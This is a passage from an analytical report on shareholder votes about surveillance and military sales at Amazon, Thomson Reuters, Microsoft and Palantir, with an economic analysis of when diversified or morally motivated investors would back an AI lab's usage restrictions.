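| 2019 | Study of government use | 28.2% | about 37% |
| 2020 | Report on customer use of certain technologies | 32.1% | 40.4% |
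| 2020 | Report on potential customer misuse | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| 2021 | Report on customer due diligence | 35.3% | – |
| 2021 | Report on customer use of certain technologies | 34.3% | – |
| 2022 | Independent study of Rekognition | 40.7% | – |
| 2024 | Report on customer due diligence | 16.8% | – |
| 2024 | Report on customer use of certain technologies | 19.1% | – |
| 2026 | Report on whether AI sales match Amazon's responsible AI policy | excluded | – |

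The 2019 figures for outside shareholders are estimates. Bezos owned or controlled about 16% of the shares, and Amazon employees calculated that excluding them raised support for a climate proposal from 31% to 41%, as GeekWire reported. The estimates for the study and the ban use the same adjustment. If insiders' share of the vote had stayed at its 2020 level, about half of the outside votes in 2022 would have favoured a study, based on the result in PRI's *Rekognition*.

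The pause evidently did not satisfy these investors, since support rose in both of the following years before falling sharply. Investors generally became less willing to back environmental and social proposals in this period, but that explains only part of the drop. Between Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2021) and Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024), support for a report on lobbying fell from 35% to 30%, and for one on packaging from 36% to 29%, while support for customer due diligence more than halved. Perhaps the anger of 2020 had faded, or investors had decided that Amazon's policies were now adequate. A proposal for a board committee on AI received even less support in 2024, at 9.7%.

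The low votes had consequences two years later. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies, a religious investor that had sponsored the 2024 due diligence proposal, asked Amazon to report on cases where its sales of AI and cloud services did not match its responsible AI policy. The new proposal, in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, mentions immigration databases that Amazon hosts, its work for Israel, and plans for facial recognition in its Ring doorbell cameras. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* reported in February 2026 that Amazon would keep the proposal off the ballot.

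Amazon relied on the resubmission thresholds to exclude the proposals, according to Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. Both of the 2024 proposals fell short of the 25% now required after three votes, though they would have comfortably passed the old threshold of 10%. The sponsors and their allies described the excluded proposals as new. It is debatable whether a report on AI policy deals with substantially the same subject as a report on customer checks. In 2019 SEC staff would have settled the question, but in 2026 they were no longer reviewing most exclusions, so Amazon in effect decided for itself.

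The sponsors, with Oxfam America and others, then urged investors to vote against four Amazon directors whom they held responsible for the exclusions, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026). NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said the fund backed every Amazon director. All of the nominees won a majority in the preliminary results reported in Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026). Voting out a director is shareholders' strongest response to an exclusion, but most of them will not do it over one missing proposal about surveillance.

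### Thomson Reuters and immigration enforcement

Thomson Reuters, best known for its news agency, also sells CLEAR, which combines billions of public and private records into profiles of individuals. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought CLEAR and access to a database of licence plate scans. A small shareholder, the British Columbia General Employees' Union (BCGEU), has challenged these sales since 2019. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, owns about 68% of the shares, so no proposal can pass without its consent. Thomson Reuters is incorporated in Ontario and Canadian law governs its shareholder proposals, so the SEC's plan to abolish Rule 14a-8 does not threaten them.

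In 2020, BCGEU asked Thomson Reuters for a report on human rights abuses that its ICE contracts might enable. The proposal won 7.6% of the total vote but 30% of the independent vote, by the union's count in *30% of Independent Shareholders call on Thomson Reuters to Examine Risks* (2020). A similar proposal won 19% of the total vote in 2021, with more than 70% of independent shareholders in favour, according to The Hill's *Majority of independent shareholders vote to review Thomson Reuters’ ICE contracts*. The exact independent figure depends on how many independent shareholders voted, but if Woodbridge voted all its shares against, 19% of the total must be a majority of the independent vote.

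In 2022 the company adopted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to look for and prevent abuses connected with their products. It also promised to assess its effects on human rights and publish the main findings. The union had asked it to adopt the principles, and it did so within a year of the 2021 vote, so shareholder pressure is a more convincing explanation here than for Amazon's pause. The decision also suggests that a family-controlled company may care what its other shareholders think, even when they cannot outvote the family.

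It is harder to credit shareholders with what happened to the contracts. Kerber and Dang (2021) reported that ICE's contract for CLEAR had expired in February 2021, before that year's vote and before the company adopted the UN principles. ICE moved the work to a competitor, LexisNexis. At that June's meeting, Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, still defended sales of CLEAR to law enforcement as a net benefit to society. Other contracts continued, including one worth $22.8 million that partly covered licence plate data. By April 2026, active contracts with ICE and its parent department were potentially worth about $60 million, according to BCGEU's *The Risk Multiplier* (2026). Some employees had asked the company not to renew its ICE contracts, but it renewed and expanded them.

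The assessments that shareholders won contained little detail. BCGEU describes the published findings from 2022 as a few high-level bullet points, with nothing on how law enforcement uses the products. The company finished a second assessment in 2025, before the large immigration operation in Minneapolis the following winter. It says that it audits customers, checks that their uses are permitted and will close the accounts of those who break the rules. To judge enforcement, an investor would need to know how many audits the company carries out and how many accounts it has closed, but it does not disclose either figure.

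In its 2026 proposal, the union asked for an independent assessment of how law enforcement uses the products, including in combination with other surveillance tools such as Palantir's. LawNext's *Ahead of June 10 Shareholder Vote, Union Investor Renews Push* (2026) reported that the board called the assessment duplicative. The board said CLEAR was not a surveillance tool and pointed out that the company's products had supported investigations of child exploitation and human trafficking. A Department of Homeland Security official told The Tyee (2026) that ICE respects civil liberties when it uses technology.

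The proposal won about 3% of the vote, probably around a tenth of the outside votes. A governance expert quoted in Kerber's *Thomson Reuters faces shareholder vote over ICE contracts* thought big investors either saw no need for the measure or did not want a confrontation with the Trump administration. Norway's fund voted against the proposal because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk.

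Support had already dropped in 2025, when a proposal to apply the UN principles to the company's generative AI products won about 20% of independent votes. LawNext attributes the decline to the company having adopted the principles. Shareholders had pushed for that commitment, and it gave the board a good answer to their next request, while the sales that worried them continued. A policy document would have been a weaker answer to a proposed ban, but judging by the votes at Amazon, a ban would have attracted far fewer votes.

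## Shareholder votes on military sales and human rights

Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI to armies and immigration agencies, and its shareholders have voted several times on proposals about these sales. One early proposal asked the board for an independent report on whether governments, including defence customers, used Microsoft's technology in ways that violated privacy and human rights. It won 20.4% of the vote, according to PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*. Each Microsoft share carries one vote and insiders own few shares, so a proposal's total support is close to its support among outside shareholders.

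The later proposals were about Microsoft's human rights due diligence, its process for finding and preventing abuses connected with its products, including those by customers.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In early 2025 journalists reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services in its war in Gaza. Microsoft investigated internally and had an outside firm do a review. In May it said neither had found evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

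On 1 July 2025, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million of Microsoft stock filed a proposal, according to their briefing, *Risky Business*. They asked for a report on how well the company's due diligence prevented, identified and dealt with customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products. The request covered violations of human rights and the laws of war but did not name any country.

In August *The Guardian* reported that Israel was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to surveil Palestinian civilians. Microsoft opened a second review and found evidence that supported the story. It cut off some Azure services to Unit 8200, the military intelligence unit involved, and told its staff on 25 September.

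Shareholders voted on 5 December. The board opposed the proposal, which won 26.34% support, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. An individual shareholder had asked for a separate report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, using Saudi Arabia as the main example. PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation* records 27.48% support for that proposal.

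The two results are so close that Gaza probably did not change many votes. Investors holding about a quarter of Microsoft's voting shares seem willing to back a reasonable request for a human rights report. But they did not back every proposal. GeekWire reported 8.75% support for a report on AI tools used by oil and gas companies, and under 1% for two proposals about censorship.

JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), campaigned against the Gaza proposal, which it saw as part of the movement to boycott Israel. ADL (2025) welcomed the proposal's defeat but was alarmed that support for such campaigns was growing.

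### Investors, employees or journalists

Journalists seem to have had the most influence on Microsoft's decision to withdraw services. Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), a message to employees that the company also filed with the SEC, says Microsoft acted "after investigating a news story" about stored phone calls from the mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The dates fit this account. Earlier, more general reports had led to the May review, which changed nothing. Microsoft withdrew services only after *The Guardian* described a particular use, based partly on information that Microsoft could not access.

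Employees can also reasonably claim credit for the withdrawal. Staff had been raising the same risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, a group that works with religious investors and supports the proposal. In August 2025 current and former workers set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters, paddled kayaks past executives' homes and held a sit-in at the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. The withdrawal came a month after the sit-in. Hossam Nasr, one of the organisers, called the withdrawal "validation that direct action works" in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

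The protests and the newspaper report both came in August, so their effects can't be separated by timing. But staff had complained for more than a year without getting a withdrawal, so their pressure was evidently not enough without the new evidence. Their pressure may still have made it harder for Microsoft to repeat its answer from May.

The investors have a weaker claim to credit for the September decision. They had filed their proposal before *The Guardian*'s report, so the proposal could have given the company another reason to take the story seriously. But the vote was ten weeks away, and the sponsors held a tiny share of the company.

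The investors may deserve more credit for two changes Microsoft announced on 5 November, a month before the vote. It introduced a channel for employees to report, anonymously if they wished, suspected breaches of its policies on how customers use its technology, and said it was strengthening its review of contracts that raise human rights concerns before signing them. Microsoft filed the announcement as extra voting material because it concerned the same subject as the proposal. The filing shows only that the company thought the message might matter to voters, and the reporting channel addresses the employees' complaints more directly than the investors'. Still, Microsoft faced a vote on whether its checks worked, which gave it an obvious reason to announce better ones beforehand.

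Microsoft enforced its restrictions against one customer when it cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military, and the November changes could improve enforcement more widely. Neither made the restrictions harder to repeal. The withdrawal was also narrow, since Microsoft kept extensive contracts with the Israeli military. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions with the Israeli military.

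### The vote due on 8 December 2026

The sponsors refiled the proposal in 2026. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, leads a group that now holds more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, nearly four times the previous year's total. The number of sponsors fell slightly, to 56, so the increase came from larger holders joining or from members holding more. Microsoft is worth about $3.3 trillion, and $300 million is less than 0.01% of that, so the group's stake is weak evidence of how the other shareholders will vote on 8 December.

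The new version of the proposal has a stronger factual basis. According to its text (IPJC, 2026), in June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its second review that confirmed the main claim about surveillance data. The sponsors object that the summary doesn't explain how the investigators worked or whether the military used the data to choose targets, and that it offers nothing to the people harmed.

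The proposal now extends its case against Microsoft's checks to the United States, citing reports that ICE uses the company's cloud in its crackdown on immigrants. Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses the cloud for mass surveillance, but some employees have filed internal ethics reports about it. Adding a US example may help the sponsors with investors who saw the 2025 proposal as an attack on Israel, but it could also lose them votes from funds that want to avoid a dispute with the US government.

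The sponsors need 15% of the vote this time to keep the right to refile, or 25% if the older proposal on defence customers counts as the same subject and falls within the five-year limit. Holloway reported that Microsoft promised to preserve proposal rights through 2027, so the sponsors have some protection if the SEC abolishes the rule before then.

### Did most of Palantir's outside shareholders back an assessment?

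Palantir makes data-analysis software for armies, intelligence agencies, police and companies, and government customers provide about 55% of its revenue. At its shareholder meeting on 3 June 2026, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked it to publish a human rights impact assessment, a study of the actual and possible harm from the use of its products. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) made a companion proposal for an independent report on how Palantir checks its defence customers in conflict zones.

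The request for an assessment won 12.47% of the total vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*. The sponsors said that 56% of non-insider shareholders had voted in favour and called the result a "resounding victory" (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026).

That figure is wrong by a factor of about two because the group counted too many insider votes when it made the usual adjustment for them. The ownership table in Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) uses an SEC definition under which executives "beneficially own" shares they could acquire within 60 days by exercising stock options or receiving stock awards. Nobody could vote those shares at the meeting. Most of them are Class B shares with ten votes each, so including them adds about 595 million votes that did not exist.

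The sponsors' 56% appears only if those votes count as insider votes. In millions of votes, the two calculations are:

| | Including options and stock awards | Shares insiders actually held |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast for or against | 2,333.1 | 2,333.1 |
| Insider votes | 1,811.2 | 1,215.8 |
| Outside votes (the first row minus the second) | 521.9 | 1,117.3 |
| Votes in favour | 290.9 | 290.9 |
| Outside support (favourable votes ÷ outside votes) | 56% | 26% |

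The insiders' 1,215.8 million votes consist of 78.7 million from Class A shares, 975.9 million from Class B and about 161.2 million from Class F, which is held in trust for the three founders.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The Class F shares carry as many votes as it takes to bring the founders to just under half of the votes present. If the founders cast half the votes, all against, a proposal that received 12.5% of the total won about 25% of the other shareholders' votes. To win 56% of those votes, it would have needed roughly 27% of the total.

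The corrected figure is almost the same as Microsoft's 26.3%. That is a respectable result for a first attempt at a company whose shareholders presumably knew it works for armies and immigration police. But about three-quarters of the outside votes were against, so Palantir's board did not go against its outside investors when it refused to carry out the assessment.

The Sisters refiled in October 2026. If outside support stays at 26% and the insiders' share of the vote doesn't change, the proposal will again win about 12.5% of the total vote, short of the 15% it needs to be safe from exclusion. To reach 15%, the sponsors need about 31% of the outside vote.

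### Alphabet and a gun maker

Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. In 2022, shareholders rejected a request for a report on the company's policies towards military and militarised police customers. The founders could have defeated the request on their own. In February 2025, Alphabet dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it did not need shareholder approval to do so.

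Military work doesn't necessarily stop when a company gives it up. The Presbyterian Church notes in its proposal that Palantir took over Google's contract for Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to identify enemy assets in surveillance data. An Alphabet shareholder who also owned Palantir through an index fund would have kept a stake in the project.

A vote at the gun maker Sturm Ruger shows what might happen if a request of this kind passed. In May 2018, three months after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a majority of votes backed a proposal from religious investors for a report on the safety of the company's products and the harm connected with them. BlackRock, Ruger's largest shareholder, voted in favour. Ruger's chief executive replied that the vote obliged the company only to write a report. The company published one the following year and did not change its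 products. Ruger sells mostly to civilians, so this is an imperfect comparison with a military contractor, but it suggests that a recent scandal can persuade the largest funds to support such a request, and that a board can satisfy it without giving up any sales.

| Year | Company and request | Total support | Outside support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Sturm Ruger: report on gun safety and harm | majority | – | Ruger published a report but did not change its products |
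| 2022 | Alphabet: report on policies towards military and militarised police customers | rejected | – | Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Before 2025 | Microsoft: independent report on government and defence customers | 20.4% | about the same | Other proposals on customers' conduct followed |
| 2025 | Microsoft: report on human rights due diligence | 26.3% | about the same | Sponsors refiled in 2026 |
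| 2025 | Microsoft: report on data centres in countries of human rights concern | 27.5% | about the same | Sponsors of the 2026 proposal raised the issue again |
| 2026 | Microsoft: report on human rights due diligence | vote due 8 December | – | – |
| 2026 | Palantir: human rights impact assessment | 12.5% | about 26% | Palantir refused; sponsors refiled in October |

### How the large funds and their advisers voted

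Public pension funds provided much of the known support at Palantir. Investor Advocates for Social Justice lists Norway's sovereign wealth fund, New York City's five pension plans, the California public employees' fund CalPERS and the British manager L&G as supporters. Norway's fund opposed the Thomson Reuters proposal, so it seems to judge these requests company by company.

In February 2026 the New York City Comptroller, who advises pension systems with about $311 billion in assets, asked Palantir to examine its work for ICE and the Department of Homeland Security and publish the findings. The reasons were mostly about oversight. The *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* argued that an independent study would let the board show that it was supervising the work's legal, reputational and civil rights risks. An investor could support this request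 and still be content for the contracts to continue.

Some investors sell their shares instead. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, recently sold its stake in Palantir. A fund that sells also gives up its vote, so the remaining shareholders may be less inclined to support the next proposal.

The sponsors do not yet know how the largest index fund managers voted. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode together own more than 22% of Palantir, or over 500 million shares. The proposal received only 291 million votes in favour, some of them from the pension funds. The four managers therefore can't all have supported it, and a large part of their shares must have been voted against it or not voted.

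Opposition would fit the recent record of BlackRock and Vanguard, which voted against all or nearly all shareholder proposals in the 2025 season, according to a report by the campaign group Majority Action cited by Investor Advocates for Social Justice. BlackRock has generally explained its votes by saying that many proposals are too prescriptive, lack economic merit or concern risks that companies already manage. The campaigners suspect another motive, citing research by As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, which found that several big managers were more likely to side with management at companies they did business with. That pattern could reflect a conflict of interest, though managers might also do more business with companies they think are well run.

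The managers have also become more cautious about pressing companies in private. In February 2025 the SEC warned that holders of more than 5% of a company's shares could lose the right to use a simpler ownership filing if they pressured management over policies. They can still vote for a human rights report, but it is now riskier for them to tell a board that their future support for directors depends on one. Such pressure might otherwise have made up for weak votes.

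Many smaller funds take advice from proxy advisers, firms that research ballot items and recommend how to vote. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, disagreed about Microsoft's due diligence proposal in 2025. ISS recommended voting for it, which GeekWire described as rare for a first-time filing, and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. ISS considers both a company's existing disclosure and any recent controversy under its guidelines, and Microsoft had just been through a serious controversy.

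Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that voting results on both shareholder and management proposals differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended. Some of this difference must reflect ISS's influence, since funds pay for its advice. But ISS also tends to favour proposals that investors would have liked anyway, so the difference overstates its influence. At Microsoft, the proposal fell well short of a majority even with ISS's support.

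### Whether existing checks are enough

Both boards argued that their companies already did what the sponsors wanted. The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025) quotes Microsoft's directors describing a "longstanding robust human rights due diligence program" that followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Palantir's directors pointed to the company's team of engineers, lawyers and philosophers working on privacy and civil liberties, and to its checks on customers before signing contracts. They said Palantir had refused some government work, for example in China, because of human rights concerns.

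The sponsors' reply is much stronger at Microsoft. The company's first review found nothing, and a newspaper then found what it had missed. Managers partly conceded the sponsors' point by announcing improvements two weeks after the board published its defence of the existing programme. One failure justifies asking how often the programme catches anything, though it doesn't prove that the whole programme is ineffective.

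Palantir disputed the allegations, saying that it sells no personal data, does not currently offer predictive policing tools and had no part in the automated targeting systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. It also argued that elected governments, rather than technology companies, should be accountable for decisions about war and law enforcement. The sponsors responded that if the reports are false, an independent assessment would be a good way to prove it.

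Palantir's better argument is that much of its government work is classified or covered by confidentiality agreements. The board said that an outside assessor therefore could not examine this work, and that shareholders would learn little from a published study. The sponsors answer that, under the UN principles, a company may withhold legitimately confidential details but should still explain how its checks work. They are right that Palantir could publish more about its methods, such as how many customers it has turned away. But the board is probably right that no public report would reveal what an army does with the software. Thomson Reuters published only a few bullet points after its first assessment, which weakens the case for such assessments.

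The difficulty of monitoring customers also undermines the boards' assurances. Palantir says law and ethics limit its ability to monitor what customers do, and Microsoft admitted it could not see activity on customers' own servers. A company in that position can't know its existing checks are enough. An AI lab whose model runs inside a classified network would have the same problem enforcing a ban on mass surveillance. It would need a contractual right to inspect, or technical controls that work without its staff watching, and it would have to refuse customers who accept neither. The shareholder proposals at Microsoft and Palantir asked for reports on due diligence, and none would have required the company to turn away a customer it could not monitor.

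## When investors gain from a restriction and when they lose

Most of the votes at Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir went against the proposals on surveillance and military sales, possibly because restrictions cost shareholders money. But some restrictions save a company money, and one that hurts some shareholders can help others who have different investments.

### The calculation

When a lab drops a restriction, it can earn extra profit, P, from customers it used to refuse. It also takes on extra costs, L, from fines, lawsuits, and customers and staff who leave. Other people suffer extra harm, H, which the lab doesn't pay for (a negative externality). All three amounts are uncertain in advance, so each is an expected value, the average of the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities.

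An investor who owns shares in this lab and nothing else wants it to drop the restriction if:

P > L

A diversified owner, such as an index fund or pension fund, also holds shares in companies that suffer some of the harm. If it bears a fraction f of H, it wants the lab to keep the restriction if:

f × H > P − L

A fund that owns 5% of every listed company receives 5% of the lab's extra profit and bears 5% of the damage to all the other listed companies. The two percentages cancel out, so for this fund f is the proportion of the harm that falls on other listed companies.

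In an invented example, dropping a restriction would bring a lab $200 million in profit and $50 million in costs, and do $500 million of harm to others. An investor who owns only the lab wants to drop the restriction, because the lab gains $150 million overall. A diversified fund breaks even when f, the share of the harm that falls on other listed companies, is 150 ÷ 500, or 0.3. If f is 40%, those companies lose $200 million and the fund wants to keep the restriction. If f is 10%, they lose $50 million and the fund wants to drop it. In both cases, dropping the restriction costs society as a whole $350 million.

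If a new law lets victims sue and L rises to $250 million, even the investor who owns only the lab wants to keep the restriction. Courts, regulators and employees can therefore lead selfish shareholders to support a restriction by making the company pay for the harm.

### Which harms return to the company

Labs do not publish estimates of these quantities, so the entries below are rough judgements.

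| Use the lab forbids | Extra profit from allowing it | Costs that return to the lab | Who bears the other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Tiny | Possibly ruinous | Everyone, including most other companies |
| Fraud and hacking | Small | Lawsuits, lost business customers | Banks, insurers, other companies and individuals |
| Secret tracking by private customers | Small to moderate | Lawsuits and privacy fines | Mostly individuals |
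| Mass surveillance by a government | Large | Staff departures, bad publicity | The people under surveillance |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Large | Staff departures, bad publicity | Soldiers and civilians, often abroad |

Almost any investor should want a ban on helping with biological weapons, since it costs the lab hardly any revenue. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a lab worth $1 trillion contributed to a disaster costing $10 trillion, at least $9 trillion of the damage would fall on others. An investor who owns only the lab may therefore support the ban but want the lab to spend too little on enforcing it. A diversified owner has much more to lose.

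Investors have much less financial reason to support the restrictions on government surveillance and autonomous weapons, which caused Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Government contracts are large, and the victims often don't know whose software the government used. Even if they do, they may have no court in which to sue.

A lab that drops these restrictions may be hurt most by staff leaving. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) argues that workers who refuse to work for a harmful company can have more effect than customers who boycott it, especially if the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. AI researchers fit that description well. But the lab is only hurt if enough of them leave, and staff who hold valuable shares have a reason to stay.

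### Owners of the whole market

The argument that diversified owners will restrain companies relies mostly on index funds. ProMarket (2022) reports that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are together the largest shareholder in 88% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They cast about a quarter of the votes at those companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020). If an AI model makes fraud cheaper to commit, these managers' funds own shares in both the lab that profits and the banks that bear the losses. On this theory, the managers have a financial reason to object as well as the votes to do so.

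*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) examines the same argument as applied to climate change and finds it weak. Tallarita points out that most large emitters are private or have a controlling owner, so index funds can't direct them. Among the AI labs, OpenAI is private, Musk controls SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority on general matters.

Tallarita also objects that the funds bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change, and that one manager may run dozens of funds with conflicting interests. In AI, a technology fund may own the labs but few of the companies they harm, while a fund that tracks the whole market owns both. The same manager generally votes both funds' shares and owes a duty to the investors in each.

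Managers also earn very little from reducing harm. If half the harm in the invented example falls on other listed companies, keeping the restriction makes the whole market $100 million better off. A manager's funds that own 7% of the market gain $7 million, and a fee of 0.1% a year on that gain brings the manager an extra $7,000 a year. That would not cover the cost of a serious study of the lab's enforcement, or make up for annoying a company whose pension business the manager might otherwise win.

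The managers may still benefit from claiming a stronger commitment to sustainability than they have. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Agency Costs of Sustainable Capitalism* (2021) calls this "rational hypocrisy" and describes it as one cause of a wide gap between what the three largest managers say about sustainability and what they do. BlackRock's and Vanguard's recent votes against nearly all shareholder proposals fit this more sceptical view.

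If another listed company takes a contract that one lab refuses, as Palantir did with Project Maven, a fund that owns shares in both has no financial reason to defend the first lab's restriction. It has a better reason to support a law or an industry standard, because a rule that applies to every supplier would prevent the harm.

Even without competition, the argument fails for harm that doesn't reduce any company's profits. If a government uses a model to find and imprison its critics, the stock market may not fall at all. H is large in any moral sense, but f is close to zero. Diversified ownership therefore protects least against surveillance and military abuses, the subjects of most of the shareholder campaigns. It protects more against cybercrime or a pandemic, which would cost other companies a lot of money.

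### Owners with moral preferences

Shareholders might also oppose a harmful use because they think it is wrong. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) observe that people pay more for free-range chicken or an electric car, and ask why the same people would want the companies they own to pursue only profit.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a company should earn as much as it legally can and let its owners give to charity. Hart and Zingales accept this where the owners can do the same good as cheaply as the company. But owners often can't undo what the company did. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings might do better to stop the sales than to spend their dividends on gun control. The same applies to surveillance, since donating to a civil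 liberties group doesn't erase anyone's data from a police database.

In their model, a shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a dollar of harm to someone else matters as much as losing a dollar themselves. The shareholder votes to avoid the harm if λ exceeds the lost profit divided by the harm. If a company can earn $150 while causing $60 of damage, or $100 while causing none, λ must be above 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83. In the invented AI case, the shareholder votes to keep the restriction if λ is above 0.3. The break-even point is the same as for f, but here the shareholder cares about the victims and needn't own any of the harmed companies.

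In that version, a shareholder with a small stake feels responsible for only a small part of the harm. Broccardo and colleagues drop this assumption, which changes the result. Someone who owns one hundred-millionth of the invented lab loses $1.50 if it keeps the restriction, while society gains $350 million. Anyone willing to pay $1.50 for society to gain that much votes to keep the restriction. In the model, shareholders vote as though their own vote will decide the outcome, since a vote makes no difference otherwise.

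They illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste product for about $19 million but chose to release it into the Ohio River, at a social cost of about $350 million. A family with a 20% stake would have borne $3.8 million of the cost of burning it, and an investor with a diversified $500,000 portfolio about 19 cents. Small shareholders can therefore be more principled than large ones, because it costs them much less. The authors stress that they have no evidence that the family who held such a stake took part in the decision.

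*Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that companies with smaller typical shareholders should pollute less. If so, a listing that moves votes from founders and venture capitalists to thousands of savers should strengthen a lab's restrictions.

Amazon's 2019 shareholder vote fits this theory badly. A proposal to ban sales of facial recognition to governments won 2.5% support, though it should have passed if most shareholders cared even slightly about the people police might wrongly identify and thought the harm exceeded the profit.

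There are at least two plausible explanations. One is that fund managers cast most of the votes, and they may not know or follow their clients' wishes. This obstacle may shrink, because some managers now let clients choose how to vote and others advertise a voting policy to attract like-minded savers. Another is that investors disagreed about the harm. Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows how large the harm is, which is a reasonable simplification for a measured pollutant. But some shareholders will think that facial recognition catches criminals and does more good than harm, and they can be as public-spirited as those who want to ban it.

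Even a perfect voting process would not let other shareholders change a company's policy if one person controls it. An earlier draft of *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) gives Facebook as an example of a company where engagement is infeasible, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

### What directors owe a diversified shareholder

In October 2022 the shareholder advocate James McRitchie sued Meta's directors in Delaware. He argued that most of Meta's shareholders were diversified, so the directors had a duty to consider the damage Meta's products did to the rest of those shareholders' portfolios. *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Alexander, 2022) sets out the case for the suit. Alexander runs The Shareholder Commons, a group that campaigns for this view of investors' interests.

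McRitchie alleged in the complaint that Meta had put engagement ahead of safety, for example by doing little about internal findings that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Institutions held 75% of the publicly traded shares. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company but controlled the vote, and most of his wealth depended on Meta. In the terms used here, McRitchie claimed that Meta's directors were comparing P with L and that the law required them to include f × H.

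In April 2024, Judge Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He held that a company's directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Directors must try to increase the company's long-term value, but they have no duty to increase the value of its shareholders' other investments.

Laster also doubted that the alternative would work better. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that portfolio thinking has "a dark side". An owner of several competitors gains if they all produce less and charge more, even though customers lose. A common owner of AI labs might likewise welcome an agreement among them to limit sales, for reasons unrelated to safety.

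The ruling gives directors wide discretion to keep a restriction. Laster wrote that they can and should consider harm to society where it affects the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper. They also may not break the law for profit, even if the fine is small. A board can defend a ban on mass surveillance by saying that dropping it would drive away staff and customers. Its defense is weaker if it admits that the ban will make the company permanently poorer and will benefit shareholders only through their other holdings.

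A company can change this by writing a narrower purpose into its charter. Laster drafted a sample clause that would limit a company to businesses that benefit diversified investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have broader duties than Meta's. The ruling concerns directors' duties, so shareholders are still free to vote for restrictions that cost the company money.

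### Do listed companies behave worse than private ones?

Hart and Zingales predict that listed companies will tend to care less about harm to others, which they call "amoral drift". In their model, takeovers cause this drift. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it behaves well and would be worth $150 if it didn't. A bidder offers $120 a share and says that anyone who refuses will later have to accept $110. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't affect the outcome, so they take the $120, even if they would have voted against the bidder's plans. A well-meaning buyer can't reverse this, because they would have to pay $150 a share for a company whose shares would be worth $100 once it behaved well again.

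This threat is fairly weak for AI labs. The authors note that American law now makes such coercive bids very difficult, and nobody can take over Anthropic or SpaceX without the consent of those who control them. The authors think some drift may remain because boards wrongly believe they must maximise the share price.

The best direct evidence concerns pollution. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) links 2,345 American companies to government records of their facilities from 2007 to 2016. It compares listed companies with independent private companies and with private companies owned by private equity funds. In the study, independent private companies emitted about 33% less greenhouse gas than listed ones, after adjusting for industry, location, size and other differences. In separate data on the heaviest emitters, the gap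 was 72%. Independent private companies also faced fewer penalties from the environmental regulator, though this result was weaker when the researchers compared closely matched firms.

The private-equity companies were no cleaner than the listed ones. This matters more for AI than the main result does, because OpenAI, or Anthropic before its listing, is much more like a company whose financial backers want to sell at a profit than like a family firm. If the same pattern held for AI labs, moving from those backers to public shareholders would change little. But only about 2% of the companies in the sample had private-equity owners, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

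The finding also depends on the adjustments being right, because before them listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue than independent private ones. It may not carry over to AI labs, either. Many of the private energy firms were cooperatives owned by their customers, and no major AI lab is. Regulators measure emissions, but nobody publishes a comparable count of AI misuse.

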